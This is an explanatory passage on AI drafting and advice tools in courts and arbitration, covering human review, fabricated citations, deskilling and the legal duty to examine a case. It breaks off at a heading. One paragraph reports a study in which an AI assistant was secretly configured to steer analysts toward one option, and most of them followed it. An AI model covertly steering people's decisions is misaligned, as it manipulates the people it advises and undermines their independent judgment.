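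This is good evidence, though it comes from the people who designed the tool. The students also had more time than court staff do. The researchers think this makes their result conservative, and they may be right about speed. But someone with four minutes could just accept the recommendation, and a study of people with more time can't rule that out.

The task suits software because the requirements form a fixed list. If the sworn declaration is missing, the assistant has to report that it found none. Other research that Worledge and colleagues describe suggests that the form of the help matters. In an experiment with 206 law students, AI highlighting of the important passages in a complaint cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone, which are one of the main things courts want from these tools, improved neither speed nor quality.

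The largest experiment involved 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. The researchers gave some of them a research assistant built on GPT-4 and six 90-minute classes on using it and checking its answers. Others got the same assistant and a general seminar on technology and law, and the rest got only the seminar. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, access alone did little. Judges with the training used the assistant four times as much, and at moderate levels of training a district resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%, with no change in the judges' working hours.

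The evidence on the quality of the rulings is more indirect. The appeal rate fell slightly. Another AI compared pairs of judgments, using a method that two Pakistani lawyers had validated, and preferred those by trained judges 59% of the time, against 42% for the control group. Both measures can miss a wrong ruling that is well written, and an AI grader may simply favor AI-assisted prose. The trial is strong evidence that trained judges can work faster without obvious harm, but it doesn't show that they reached the right result more often.

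These studies also leave open how often a judge should resist the advice. Language models may be much harder to resist than risk scores, because they can produce arguments for their advice. In an Anthropic study, 50 professional analysts advised a fictional farmers' cooperative on four choices, each between two reasonable options, with an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to favor one of them. The analysts chose the AI's option 86% of the time, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases*. Those who already had a view changed it in 60% of the cases where the assistant disagreed. By comparison, the Wisconsin judge's agreement with the risk score rose by less than six points. Because both options were reasonable, the analysts' changes were not necessarily mistakes.

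Deciding before seeing AI advice seems to help when the advice is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which participants judged cases from testimony. When the AI was wrong, participants who gave their verdict before seeing its advice were closer to what the testimony indicated than those who saw the advice first. When the AI was right, seeing its advice first appeared to help in the smaller experiment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the larger one. So requiring judges to decide first may reduce accuracy less than one might expect.

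### When is the pair better than either alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small margin of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

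Berger and colleagues, who favour having the human and the AI decide separately, cite this research as evidence that AI advice tends to improve human decisions. Others cite it as proof that human-AI teams fail. Both readings are fair, because the first compares the team with the human alone and the second compares it with the AI alone. The first comparison should matter to a court that will keep its judges regardless, and the second to a court deciding whether it needs a judge at all.

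A judge with AI advice can do better than she would alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose that a judge is right in 800 of 1,000 motions and the AI in 900, and that their errors are independent. Both are right in 720 motions, only the AI in 180, and only the judge in 80. Suppose also that the judge responds to disagreement as people did in the ten datasets that Berger's team analysed, accepting the AI's answer 34% of the time when it is right and rejecting it 80% of the time when it is wrong. She ends up right in about 845 motions, which is 45 more than without advice and 55 fewer than the AI alone. To match the AI, she would have to accept about 64% of its correct answers when they disagree and still reject 80% of its wrong ones.

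The losses in the meta-analysis came mainly from tasks in which people chose between options. Tasks in which people created something, such as text, showed gains, but this finding is less certain because only a small share of the experiments involved such tasks. A judge who uses AI to draft a ruling does both kinds of work. The draft might improve the writing, but the judge might accept or reject the wrong parts and reach a worse decision than the AI's.

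The pooled experiments are also mostly short, and their participants often had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Julian Berger and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same research in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that combinations of people and AI did relatively better when people were told after each case whether they had been right. When the AI also explained its answers, combinations with this feedback tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with worse results. The experiments also differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the whole cause, but the result fits the finding that people predict reoffending better when they learn the outcome each time.

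Judges rarely get feedback on whether their decisions were right. A bail judge may never hear what became of the people she released, and a civil judge learns about her mistakes mainly from the few losing parties who appeal. A court could provide some feedback by having a panel of lawyers check old files, mixing those files into a judge's queue, and telling her afterwards which ones she and the AI got wrong. Default judgments would be a good place to start, because lawyers can usually agree on whether a sworn declaration is in the file.

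## Does human review stay real as the volume grows?

The experiments on AI advice mostly tested people who had time to think and knew they were being studied. A judge with a long queue of cases works under different conditions, and critics of human review argue that she will eventually sign whatever the software drafts.

### Minutes per case

A judge who works 1,800 hours a year and has 2,000 cases can spend 54 minutes on each. With 10,000 cases, she has just under 11 minutes for each, including hearings. At a minute a page, the food supplier's 200-page file takes three hours and twenty minutes to read. In 11 minutes, the judge can read the AI's draft ruling and glance at the contract, but she won't get to the email on page 170.

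Some courts are already approaching such numbers. Brazil averages roughly 4,100 pending cases per judge, so a judge who had to clear them all in one year would have 26 minutes for each. The Los Angeles staff who check default judgments have about four minutes per case. Drafting software may push caseloads up further, because courts may use the time it saves to give each judge more cases.

The judge can spend more time on some cases than others. If she spends two minutes on each of 9,000 routine drafts, she uses 300 hours and has an hour and a half for each of the other 1,000 cases. This is sensible, and busy judges probably already do something like it. But someone has to identify the routine cases first, and the supplier's suit looks like an ordinary late claim until a reader finds the email.

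### When review removes more errors than it adds

Review makes a court more accurate only if the judge corrects wrong AI drafts more often than she overturns correct ones. For example, the AI might rightly treat "sort out what we owe" in an email as an acknowledgment of the debt, but the judge might skim the email, find the phrase too vague and wrongly dismiss the suit.

Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong drafts that the judge fixes, and *s* the share of correct drafts that she makes wrong. Review reduces errors when *e* × *f* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *s*.

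Suppose that an AI's draft rulings are wrong 2% of the time, and that the judge who reviews them fixes half of the wrong drafts and spoils 1% of the correct ones. In 10,000 cases, the AI produces 200 wrong drafts. The judge fixes 100 of them but spoils 98 of the 9,800 correct ones, so the court issues 198 wrong rulings. At 11 minutes a case, her review takes about a year of full-time work and reduces the number of wrong rulings by two.

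| Share of AI drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts in 10,000 | Errors the judge fixes | Correct drafts she spoils | Wrong rulings after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |

The same judge is very useful when the AI is wrong 10% of the time but does harm when it is wrong 1% of the time, even though her skill hasn't changed. A better AI leaves her fewer errors to find and more correct drafts to wrongly change.

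These rates are illustrations, and nobody appears to have measured them for judges. The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed give rough rates for other people. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. Given how often people kept their own answer when they disagreed with the AI, they corrected about 45% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 18% of its right ones. Reviewers like these improve on the AI only if it is wrong more than about 29% of the time. Judges would probably spoil fewer drafts, because they know their field and have to give reasons for a change, while most of the people in the datasets only had to pick a label.

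A court could reduce the spoiling further by letting the judge change a draft's result only if she can point to a page of the file or a legal authority that the draft got wrong. If that cut the spoiled share from 1% to 0.1%, the 200 wrong drafts would become about 110 wrong rulings. But a judge with 11 minutes will rarely find the page she needs, so she may also fix fewer errors under this rule.

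The table's totals count all errors equally, so they may undervalue a judge who misses small mistakes in the amount owed but catches the drafts that would wrongly put a family out of its home.

Rare errors are also hard to watch for. A judge who handles 10,000 cases over 225 working days signs about 44 drafts a day. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, that is fewer than one a day on average. She could sign them all unread and still be right 98% of the time, and neither she nor her court would notice much difference from day to day.

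### Two withdrawn rulings

Some reviews have already failed publicly. In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out errors that looked like the work of AI. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had paused a state law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. His order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the state law and mentioned four people who appear nowhere in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities suit against CorMedix. Defence lawyers complained that it attributed statements to their clients that they hadn't made, quoted passages that the cited decisions don't contain and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases.

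Chuck Grassley, the Iowa senator who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to judges Wingate and Neals in October 2025. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. Both judges said that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but that someone had mistakenly put an early draft on the public docket before that review.

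The Senate inquiry established, from the judges' own accounts, that staff had used AI and that nobody had caught the errors before publication. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft himself before it went out, which is the most important fact for understanding how review fails. Each judge either issued a ruling he had not read or read it and failed to notice that it named people who weren't in his case.

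Both judges then tightened their procedures. Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him, and has staff print every cited case and attach it to the final version. These steps should catch errors like the ones in his order, but they require a second clerk, and state trial judges such as Schwartz don't have even one research attorney to themselves.

Neals put his chambers' ban on generative AI in writing. This is a modest change, since the ban was already a spoken rule when the intern broke it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) quotes other judges and law professors who would rather judges learn to use the technology.

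Grassley also asked the judges to restore the faulty rulings to the docket so that the public could see what had happened. Wingate declined because he worried that people without lawyers might cite his ruling. A copy survives as an exhibit to a later motion. His concern was reasonable, but a prominent warning on the ruling would have addressed it and kept the record of the errors easy to find.

In both cases the losing side had lawyers with the time and motive to check everything, a safeguard that default judgments lack. Mississippi's attorney general objected within days, and CorMedix's lawyers within about three weeks.

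### A dog named Kyra and a copied brief

A fake case ended up in a California court order even though no AI was involved on the judge's side. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes a dispute between two former partners over visits to their dog. A blogger's article on Reddit had described a California Supreme Court decision on pet custody that doesn't exist. The woman's lawyer cited the decision in a letter, and the woman repeated it in a sworn statement. The man lost at the hearing, and the court told his lawyer to write up the order. She included the fake case along with another one, and the court commissioner who had heard the dispute signed the order.

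Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* names the process in which each person who handles a citation has more reason to trust it than the last person did, because it has already appeared in a legal document. A judge who signs an AI's draft is in a similar position if the draft relies on the parties' papers.

The appeal court's full opinion, reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, holds that a judge abuses her discretion if she relies on fictional cases, and it tells courts to verify the citations in every order they sign. But the court let the order stand because the man's lawyer had drafted it and never objected. It fined the woman's lawyer $5,000 and did not penalize the commissioner, who has since become a judge. According to Saxena, a San Diego judge at a Stanford conference went further than the court, describing the outcome as a reprimand of the trial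 judge and saying that signing such work unchecked is grounds for discipline.

A case from Fresno County is more worrying because the judge had been warned. A mother asked for an order to protect her young son from his father. The father's closing brief cited a case that doesn't exist and misstated the legal definition of abuse, and the mother's lawyer promptly told the court about both errors. The judge still ruled for the father, in wording that matched his brief almost exactly, down to a missing space after a section symbol. The California Court of Appeal reversed the ruling about 17 months later in *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) and sent the case to a different trial judge.

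This weakens the case for relying on the parties to find errors, as Schwartz's plan for discovery disputes would. The mother's lawyer objected, as lawyers would have to under such a plan, but the objections made no difference until the appeal. Objections help only if the judge has time to read them and does so.

Nobody knows how common such failures are. CalMatters reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks AI mistakes in court cases, has documented hundreds by litigants, lawyers and judges, including nearly 90 cases in California since August 2024. Most involve lawyers or people representing themselves. Fake citations make up most of the public examples, partly because anyone with a legal database can prove that a case doesn't exist, while omissions are harder to spot.

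### Do reviewers lose the skill to review?

A judge could also review badly because she is out of practice at deciding cases from scratch. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to point out such growths in late 2021. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

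Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been out of medical school for an average of almost 28 years. The fall is surprisingly large for so short a time.

Loss of skill may not explain the whole fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which makes growths less likely, and more of them were men, which makes growths more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and Sánchez notes that seasonal variation or a general trend could explain some of the change. The number of advanced growths found per examination stayed the same, which suggests that the doctors mostly missed smaller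 or less dangerous ones.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from Norway. Thirteen doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies over three phases, before, during and after their use of AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell back to 36.3% without it, which was not clearly different from their starting rate.

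Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the conflict isn't simply between rival research groups. The Norwegian trial has the better design because it followed the same doctors through a planned sequence. But it was too small to rule out a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software also gave those doctors little help while they had it, so they may have kept their skills because they never came to depend on it.

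Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who first learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors.

No similar study of judges appears to exist, and the comparison with doctors is loose. The colonoscopy software marks a spot on a screen while the doctor still does the whole examination, whereas a drafting tool does the reading, weighing and writing, which is most of what a judge would need to practise. Doctors also learn from laboratory results whether a growth they removed was dangerous, and judges rarely get such feedback. Both differences suggest that judges would lose skill faster than doctors, although habits formed over twenty years of writing rulings may last.

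The bigger problem is probably training the next generation. Law clerks learn to judge an argument by writing memos on ordinary motions, and new judges learn on simple cases before they get hard ones. Ehrlich's division of work would leave new judges only the hard cases. Most judges in the United States have already worked for years as lawyers, which helps, but AI is taking over routine work in law firms too. Countries such as Portugal, where people can become judges early in their careers, depend more on what judges learn on the job.

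A court could protect this experience by reserving some ordinary cases for judges to decide without AI. If the judge with 10,000 cases decided 100 of them this way at three hours each, she would use 300 hours, and her time for each of the others would fall from about 11 minutes to nine. That reduction seems reasonable, especially for judges in their first few years. The court could also compare her rulings in the reserved cases with the AI's.

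### Why a draft is harder to resist than a score

Judges often override risk scores, and Virginia's sentencing score lost influence over time. These findings are the best evidence against the claim that human review always decays.

These findings may not carry over to written drafts. *Man and machine*, the review that brings most of this research together, excludes software that generates documents, so it offers no evidence on drafts. The main reason to expect a difference is the effort that disagreeing takes. A bail judge who disagrees with a score announces a different decision, which takes no longer than agreeing. But a civil judge who disagrees with a 15-page draft ruling has to write another one, or at least rewrite the analysis and check that the rest still makes sense. If she has 11 minutes for the case, she doesn't have time to do that.

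A bail judge also sees the defendant and hears from the lawyers, so she has information the score lacks and a reason to trust her own judgment. A judge deciding the restaurant owner's motion has no such advantage, because the software has the same papers and has read all of them.

If software let the judge reject the result with one click and get a draft of the opposite ruling, disagreeing would take her little more effort than signing. She would then have a second AI draft to check, but she would at least have made the decision herself.

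### Testing whether reviewers pay attention

A court can't tell from how often its judges change AI drafts whether they are paying attention. If judges change 8% of drafts one year and 2% the next, the AI may have improved or the judges may have stopped checking. The Los Angeles rule that judges must edit each draft makes the figure even less useful.

Planted errors would distinguish between the two explanations. Airport security services already use software that projects images of guns and knives onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A court could take drafts that a panel of lawyers had checked, delete the paragraph about an email or change a date in some of them, and put them in the judge's queue. It should also include the unaltered drafts, to show how often she introduces an error into a correct one.

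Reviewing 40 planted errors a year, at 11 minutes each, would take the judge about seven hours. The lawyers who prepare the drafts would do most of the work. If she caught 20 of the errors, the court could estimate that she catches between a third and two thirds of errors of that kind. That estimate is imprecise for one judge, but results from the whole court would be precise enough. Seeing errors more often might also keep her alert.

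The court's software would need to automatically block planted drafts from becoming real rulings. This is a serious danger, since Wingate and Neals both blamed the wrong version reaching the docket. The court should also show each judge's score only to that judge and publish the results for the group. Otherwise judges might reasonably see the tests as a way for superiors to control them, as with the alerts in China.

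Random full rehearings would measure how many real rulings are wrong, which planted errors can't. A second judge would decide a random sample of finished cases from the file, without seeing the draft or the signed ruling. At three hours each, 100 rehearings would take 300 hours. But if 2% of rulings are wrong, the sample would contain only about two of them, and a second judge who is wrong 5% of the time would add about five false alarms, so the court would need a panel to settle the disagreements. To tell an error rate of 2% from one of 1%, it would need roughly 2,300 rehearings under each system, or nearly four years of one judge's work per system. Only a large judiciary, or several small ones together, could do this.

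None of the pilots in Los Angeles, Riverside, Michigan or Québec has announced that it uses planted errors or random rehearings. A court might use them without saying so, but one that wanted the public to trust its reviews would have good reason to publish the results.

National Law Review's *AI for Judges Is Both Inevitable and a Good Thing, Done Correctly* (2025), an opinion piece, objects to checking duties in general because they add pressure on already overloaded judges. It recommends better software instead. That would help, but judges get less practice spotting the AI's errors as those errors become rarer. The objection is stronger against rules that make every judge verify every citation by hand, which software linked to a legal database can do more reliably. Spending seven hours a year on planted errors is a much lighter burden.

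Caseload limits deal with the shortage of time directly. American federal courts have a weak version of this, in which they consider asking Congress for another judge when a district passes about 430 filings per judge, counting difficult cases more heavily. But Congress can refuse, and cases keep arriving in the meantime. A limit on review would instead set a minimum time for each AI draft. At 20 minutes a draft, one judge could review 5,400 cases a year, so a court with 10,000 would need almost two judges.

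If the court can't get the second judge, it could let the queue grow, spend less time reviewing each ruling before signing it, or issue 4,600 rulings with a plain statement that no human has reviewed them, starting with the cases where a mistake is easiest to undo. The third option would be more honest than signing all 10,000, but in many places it would require new legislation.

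## What does the law require the human to do?

In most countries a court that issued AI rulings no person had reviewed would probably be breaking the law. It is much less clear how much a person must do before an AI's draft becomes her own decision. The rules impose three duties, which people often run together:

- A human must sign. A named person issues the ruling and answers for it.
- A human must have the power to change the result. She needs the authority, the skill and a practical way to overrule the software.
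- A human must examine the case. She reads enough of the evidence and arguments to reach a view of her own.

Suppose a judge signs a draft dismissing a food supplier's suit without opening the file. She could have changed the result, but she hasn't examined the case.

### Where help becomes delegation

Arbitrators often use tribunal secretaries, assistants who organise the papers and sometimes write first drafts. Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) compares AI with these secretaries. The London Court of International Arbitration allows secretaries to draft awards if the parties approve and the arbitrators supervise, but never allows arbitrators to delegate the decision. Guidance from the International Chamber of Commerce, which also runs arbitrations, is stricter: an arbitrator with a secretary must still personally review the file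 and draft the decision.

In assessing whether an arbitrator has delegated her decision to AI, Aceris Law looks at the task she gives it and what she does with the answer. If she asks it to find past rulings on whether vague emails acknowledge a debt, she is doing research. If she asks whether an email saying "sort out what we owe" acknowledges the debt in her case, she is asking it to judge. She could still weigh its answer and reject it, so asking the question doesn't by itself mean she has delegated the decision.

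The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators is stricter. In its 2025 guideline, it advises arbitrators not to give AI tasks such as legal analysis or research where this could influence a decision. Read literally, that would rule out most of what an AI adviser does. But such guidelines generally bind an arbitrator only if the parties or the arbitration body adopt them.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

On April 22, 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award over the arbitrator's use of AI, the first known annulment of its kind (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). The same court tested AI assistants on its own judges.

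The underlying dispute resembles the supplier's. Osman, a care provider, claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority for a period when it had beds available but was not paid. Its agreement gave it 90 days to send written notice of a dispute. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and Osman sent the notice in August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument in July 2025 and a month later dismissed the claim as too late.

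Osman and ARIHQ, the association that represents it, asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. One was that the 90-day limit was unlawful, because Quebec law forbids contracts that change the three-year period for suing. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a Quebec court can't annul an award for an error of law, and because the province's Court of Appeal had already accepted a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. Given that precedent, the arbitrator's result may well have been right.

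Their other ground was that he had handed part of the decision to AI. He had cited one article, three court decisions and one arbitral award to support his own reasoning. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and the province's legal information service confirmed that the arbitral award didn't exist. The nearest real ruling concerned a 30-day limit set by the labour code, but he had cited it for a limit set by contract. He cited other cases only when summarizing the parties' arguments.

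Quebec courts can annul an award if the arbitrator didn't follow the agreed procedure, so Sheehan had to show that the procedure required the arbitrator to write the decision himself. He gave several reasons. The parties choose their arbitrator, here from a list of ten names, and can expect that person to decide. Writing reasons is also part of deciding, because a judge may not discover that her first impression was wrong until she tries to justify it. And an arbitrator must keep his deliberations secret, which bars him from discussing an undecided case with outsiders.

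Arbitrators may still use research assistants and clerks, get help with translation and citations, draw on the lawyers' notes and consult colleagues. They must remain responsible for the drafting, so that nobody else controls the reasons for the decision.

A breach also has to be serious. Sheehan asked how far it damaged the integrity of the process and how much it affected the award. Because the fake authorities were central, he thought a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. He added that minimal use of AI, or its use on a minor issue, might not justify annulment. A correct decision might also survive an ordinary appeal, where judges can check whether it is correct.

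The weakest step in the ruling is inferring from fake citations that the arbitrator delegated his decision. Jeanniot told a trade publication that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. If that is true, he delegated only the citations, and Sheehan's own list permits help with those. But that doesn't save the award, because he failed to examine the law on either account. An arbitrator who reads the cases he cites may find that they contradict his conclusion, and Jeanniot didn't read them.

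The ruling could influence courts elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec provision closely mirrors one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards. Most courts that apply the treaty also require either a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the result.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American court had a chance to consider the same question four months earlier. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games on the Steam platform, claimed in an arbitration that its owner, Valve, had overcharged him by about $3,267. The arbitrator rejected his claims in January 2025, and LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing in part that the arbitrator had "outsourc[ed] his adjudicative role" to AI.

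His evidence was thin. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), the award contained facts that nobody had presented, including a remark about horror content on Roblox, which LaPaglia's lawyers described as a children's game. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person had written that passage, and the response was that AI probably had. According to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, LaPaglia also alleged that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article, wanted to finish before a trip, and produced 29 pages soon after the last briefs.

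Valve replied that ChatGPT's opinion was the only real evidence, and that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own lawyer for citing fabricated cases. ChatGPT's guess is almost worthless as evidence. The stray facts are better evidence, but an arbitrator could also have picked them up from something he read.

The US District Court for the Southern District of California weighed none of this in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025). It dismissed the case on December 9 because federal courts may hear only certain disputes, and this one did not qualify. LaPaglia had made federal antitrust claims in the arbitration, but his request to cancel the award raised no question of federal law. Federal courts can also hear disputes between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake, but the arbitrator had awarded nothing, and LaPaglia had sought at most about $9,800 in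 damages. A Washington state court had already confirmed the award.

In May 2026, the US Supreme Court made federal review of arbitration awards somewhat easier. NCLC's *Implications of the Latest Supreme Court Arbitration Case* explains that a federal court that paused a case for arbitration can now also review the award. This does not help someone like LaPaglia, who went straight to arbitration, so the first American ruling on an AI-written award may come from a state court or from a commercial dispute with much more at stake.

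### England's position statement

The English judiciary relies on policy, set out in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on October 9. Scottish Legal News reports that AI may not displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The judge must review, verify and approve every AI output she uses, and remains fully accountable. Rose (2026) adds in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. Pilots also tested how much checking the tools' output needs.

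The duty to verify covers the AI's output, not the file, so a judge could fully comply without ever reading the email on page 170. The ban on displacing her assessment of the evidence should cover this, but it is much vaguer.

The statement is also addressed mainly to the senior judges and officials who adopt AI tools. A losing party probably couldn't sue over a breach and would have to appeal on ordinary grounds such as unfair procedure or inadequate reasons.

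Such a policy may not stop standardised summaries and risk scores from leading to standardised rulings, a danger raised by Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the country's most senior judges, in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. The courts would look independent, and each judge might sincerely believe she had examined the case, while technology that judges can't inspect controlled the information they received.

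### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced by SpringLex, classes a tool as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Tools for arbitration and similar procedures are classed the same way. Companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, notice errors, resist automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Courts that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

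These rules clearly require a human with the power to change the result. They come close to imposing a duty to examine, because an overseer must be able to notice errors, but they don't require her to read the file. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU lawmakers did not write a similar rule for court rulings.

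*Recital 61* of the Act goes further, stating that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". But recitals guide the interpretation of a law and don't create obligations by themselves.

Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A court therefore can't avoid the category just because a judge signs the ruling. The Act exempts tools that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. But the Commission gives the example of a system that searches past decisions for similar cases and also suggests text for the final ruling, which counts as high-risk as a whole even if one part on its own might qualify for the exemption. The software in Los Angeles would almost certainly be high-risk in Europe.

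No court has to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for AI systems used in courts. A tool already in use by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A court that introduces a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore have nearly three years before the tool has to comply.

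### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that national or EU law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. The GDPR protects individuals, so the supplier could rely on this right only if she traded under her own name and not through a company.

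In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read this rule broadly in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time.

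By the same reasoning, an AI draft that judges almost always sign could count as the decision. But the comparison isn't exact, because a court is responsible for both the draft and the signature. The Court of Justice was worried that if SCHUFA's score didn't count as a decision, the loan applicant would have nobody to hold to account, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

European data protection regulators explained in 2018 what human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. This is probably the clearest statement of the duty to examine in European guidance, but the GDPR bars those regulators from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity.

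### Judges who must be persons

Constitutions mostly specify only who may sign a ruling. California's requires a judge of a court of record to have spent the previous ten years as a State Bar member or as such a judge, and software can't join the bar. Both parties can agree to have a temporary judge try their case, but that judge must also be a bar member, so they couldn't choose an AI.

The US Constitution assumes that federal judges are human but doesn't expressly require it. It lets them keep their jobs "during good Behaviour" and protects their pay. It doesn't require them to be lawyers either. French arbitration law is more explicit, and Mayer Brown notes that it allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator.

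| Rule | Must a human sign or decide? | Must she be able to change the result? | Must she examine the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's *ARIHQ* ruling | Yes | Yes | Yes, at least the law she relies on |
| ICC guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes, the file |
| English statement | Yes | Yes | Every AI output, and less clearly the file |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Only in a recital | Yes | Partly |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes, in regulators' guidance |
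| California Constitution | Yes | Implied | No |

### Proving that nobody read the file

American law has struggled with the duty to examine evidence since long before AI. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court considered a complaint that the Secretary of Agriculture had set livestock agents' fees without hearing or reading the evidence. It held that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants could sift and analyse the evidence for him. When the dispute returned to the Court five years later, the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary in court about how carefully he had studied the record. The justices held that he should not have been made to answer, and compared it to questioning a judge about how she reached a decision.

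An official had to examine the evidence, but the people affected could hardly ever prove that he hadn't. Anyone who suspects that a judge signed an AI's draft unread now faces the same problem. In Quebec, Sheehan could infer a breach because the award itself contained fake citations. He applied the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, and needed no expert or confession. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect a breach without such blatant errors.

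Better software will make a judge's carelessness harder to prove. A tool that cites only real cases eliminates fake citations, the most obvious sign of a careless judge, without making her more careful. If a draft ruling cites real cases but leaves out the email on page 170, the supplier can show that the ruling is wrong but not that nobody read the page.

Computer records could help show whether a judge read the evidence herself. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log their activity automatically and courts to keep the logs for at least six months. If the logs also recorded use of the case file, they might show that a judge had the draft open for four minutes and never opened the exhibits, though she might have read them on paper. The secrecy of deliberations, which Sheehan cites as an argument against delegation, also gives courts a reason to keep such logs private. A court could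 release them only to the appeal judges, and only when a ruling ignores important evidence. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a record of how they use AI, but this is weaker evidence because the arbitrator writes it herself.

A simpler remedy is to require every ruling to address the losing side's main evidence. A ruling against the supplier would have to explain why the email doesn't count, and if it didn't mention the email, the supplier could appeal on that ground alone. The AI could write the explanation, so this wouldn't prove that the judge had thought about the email, but the judge would have to sign a text that discusses it.

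### Ben Green's criticism

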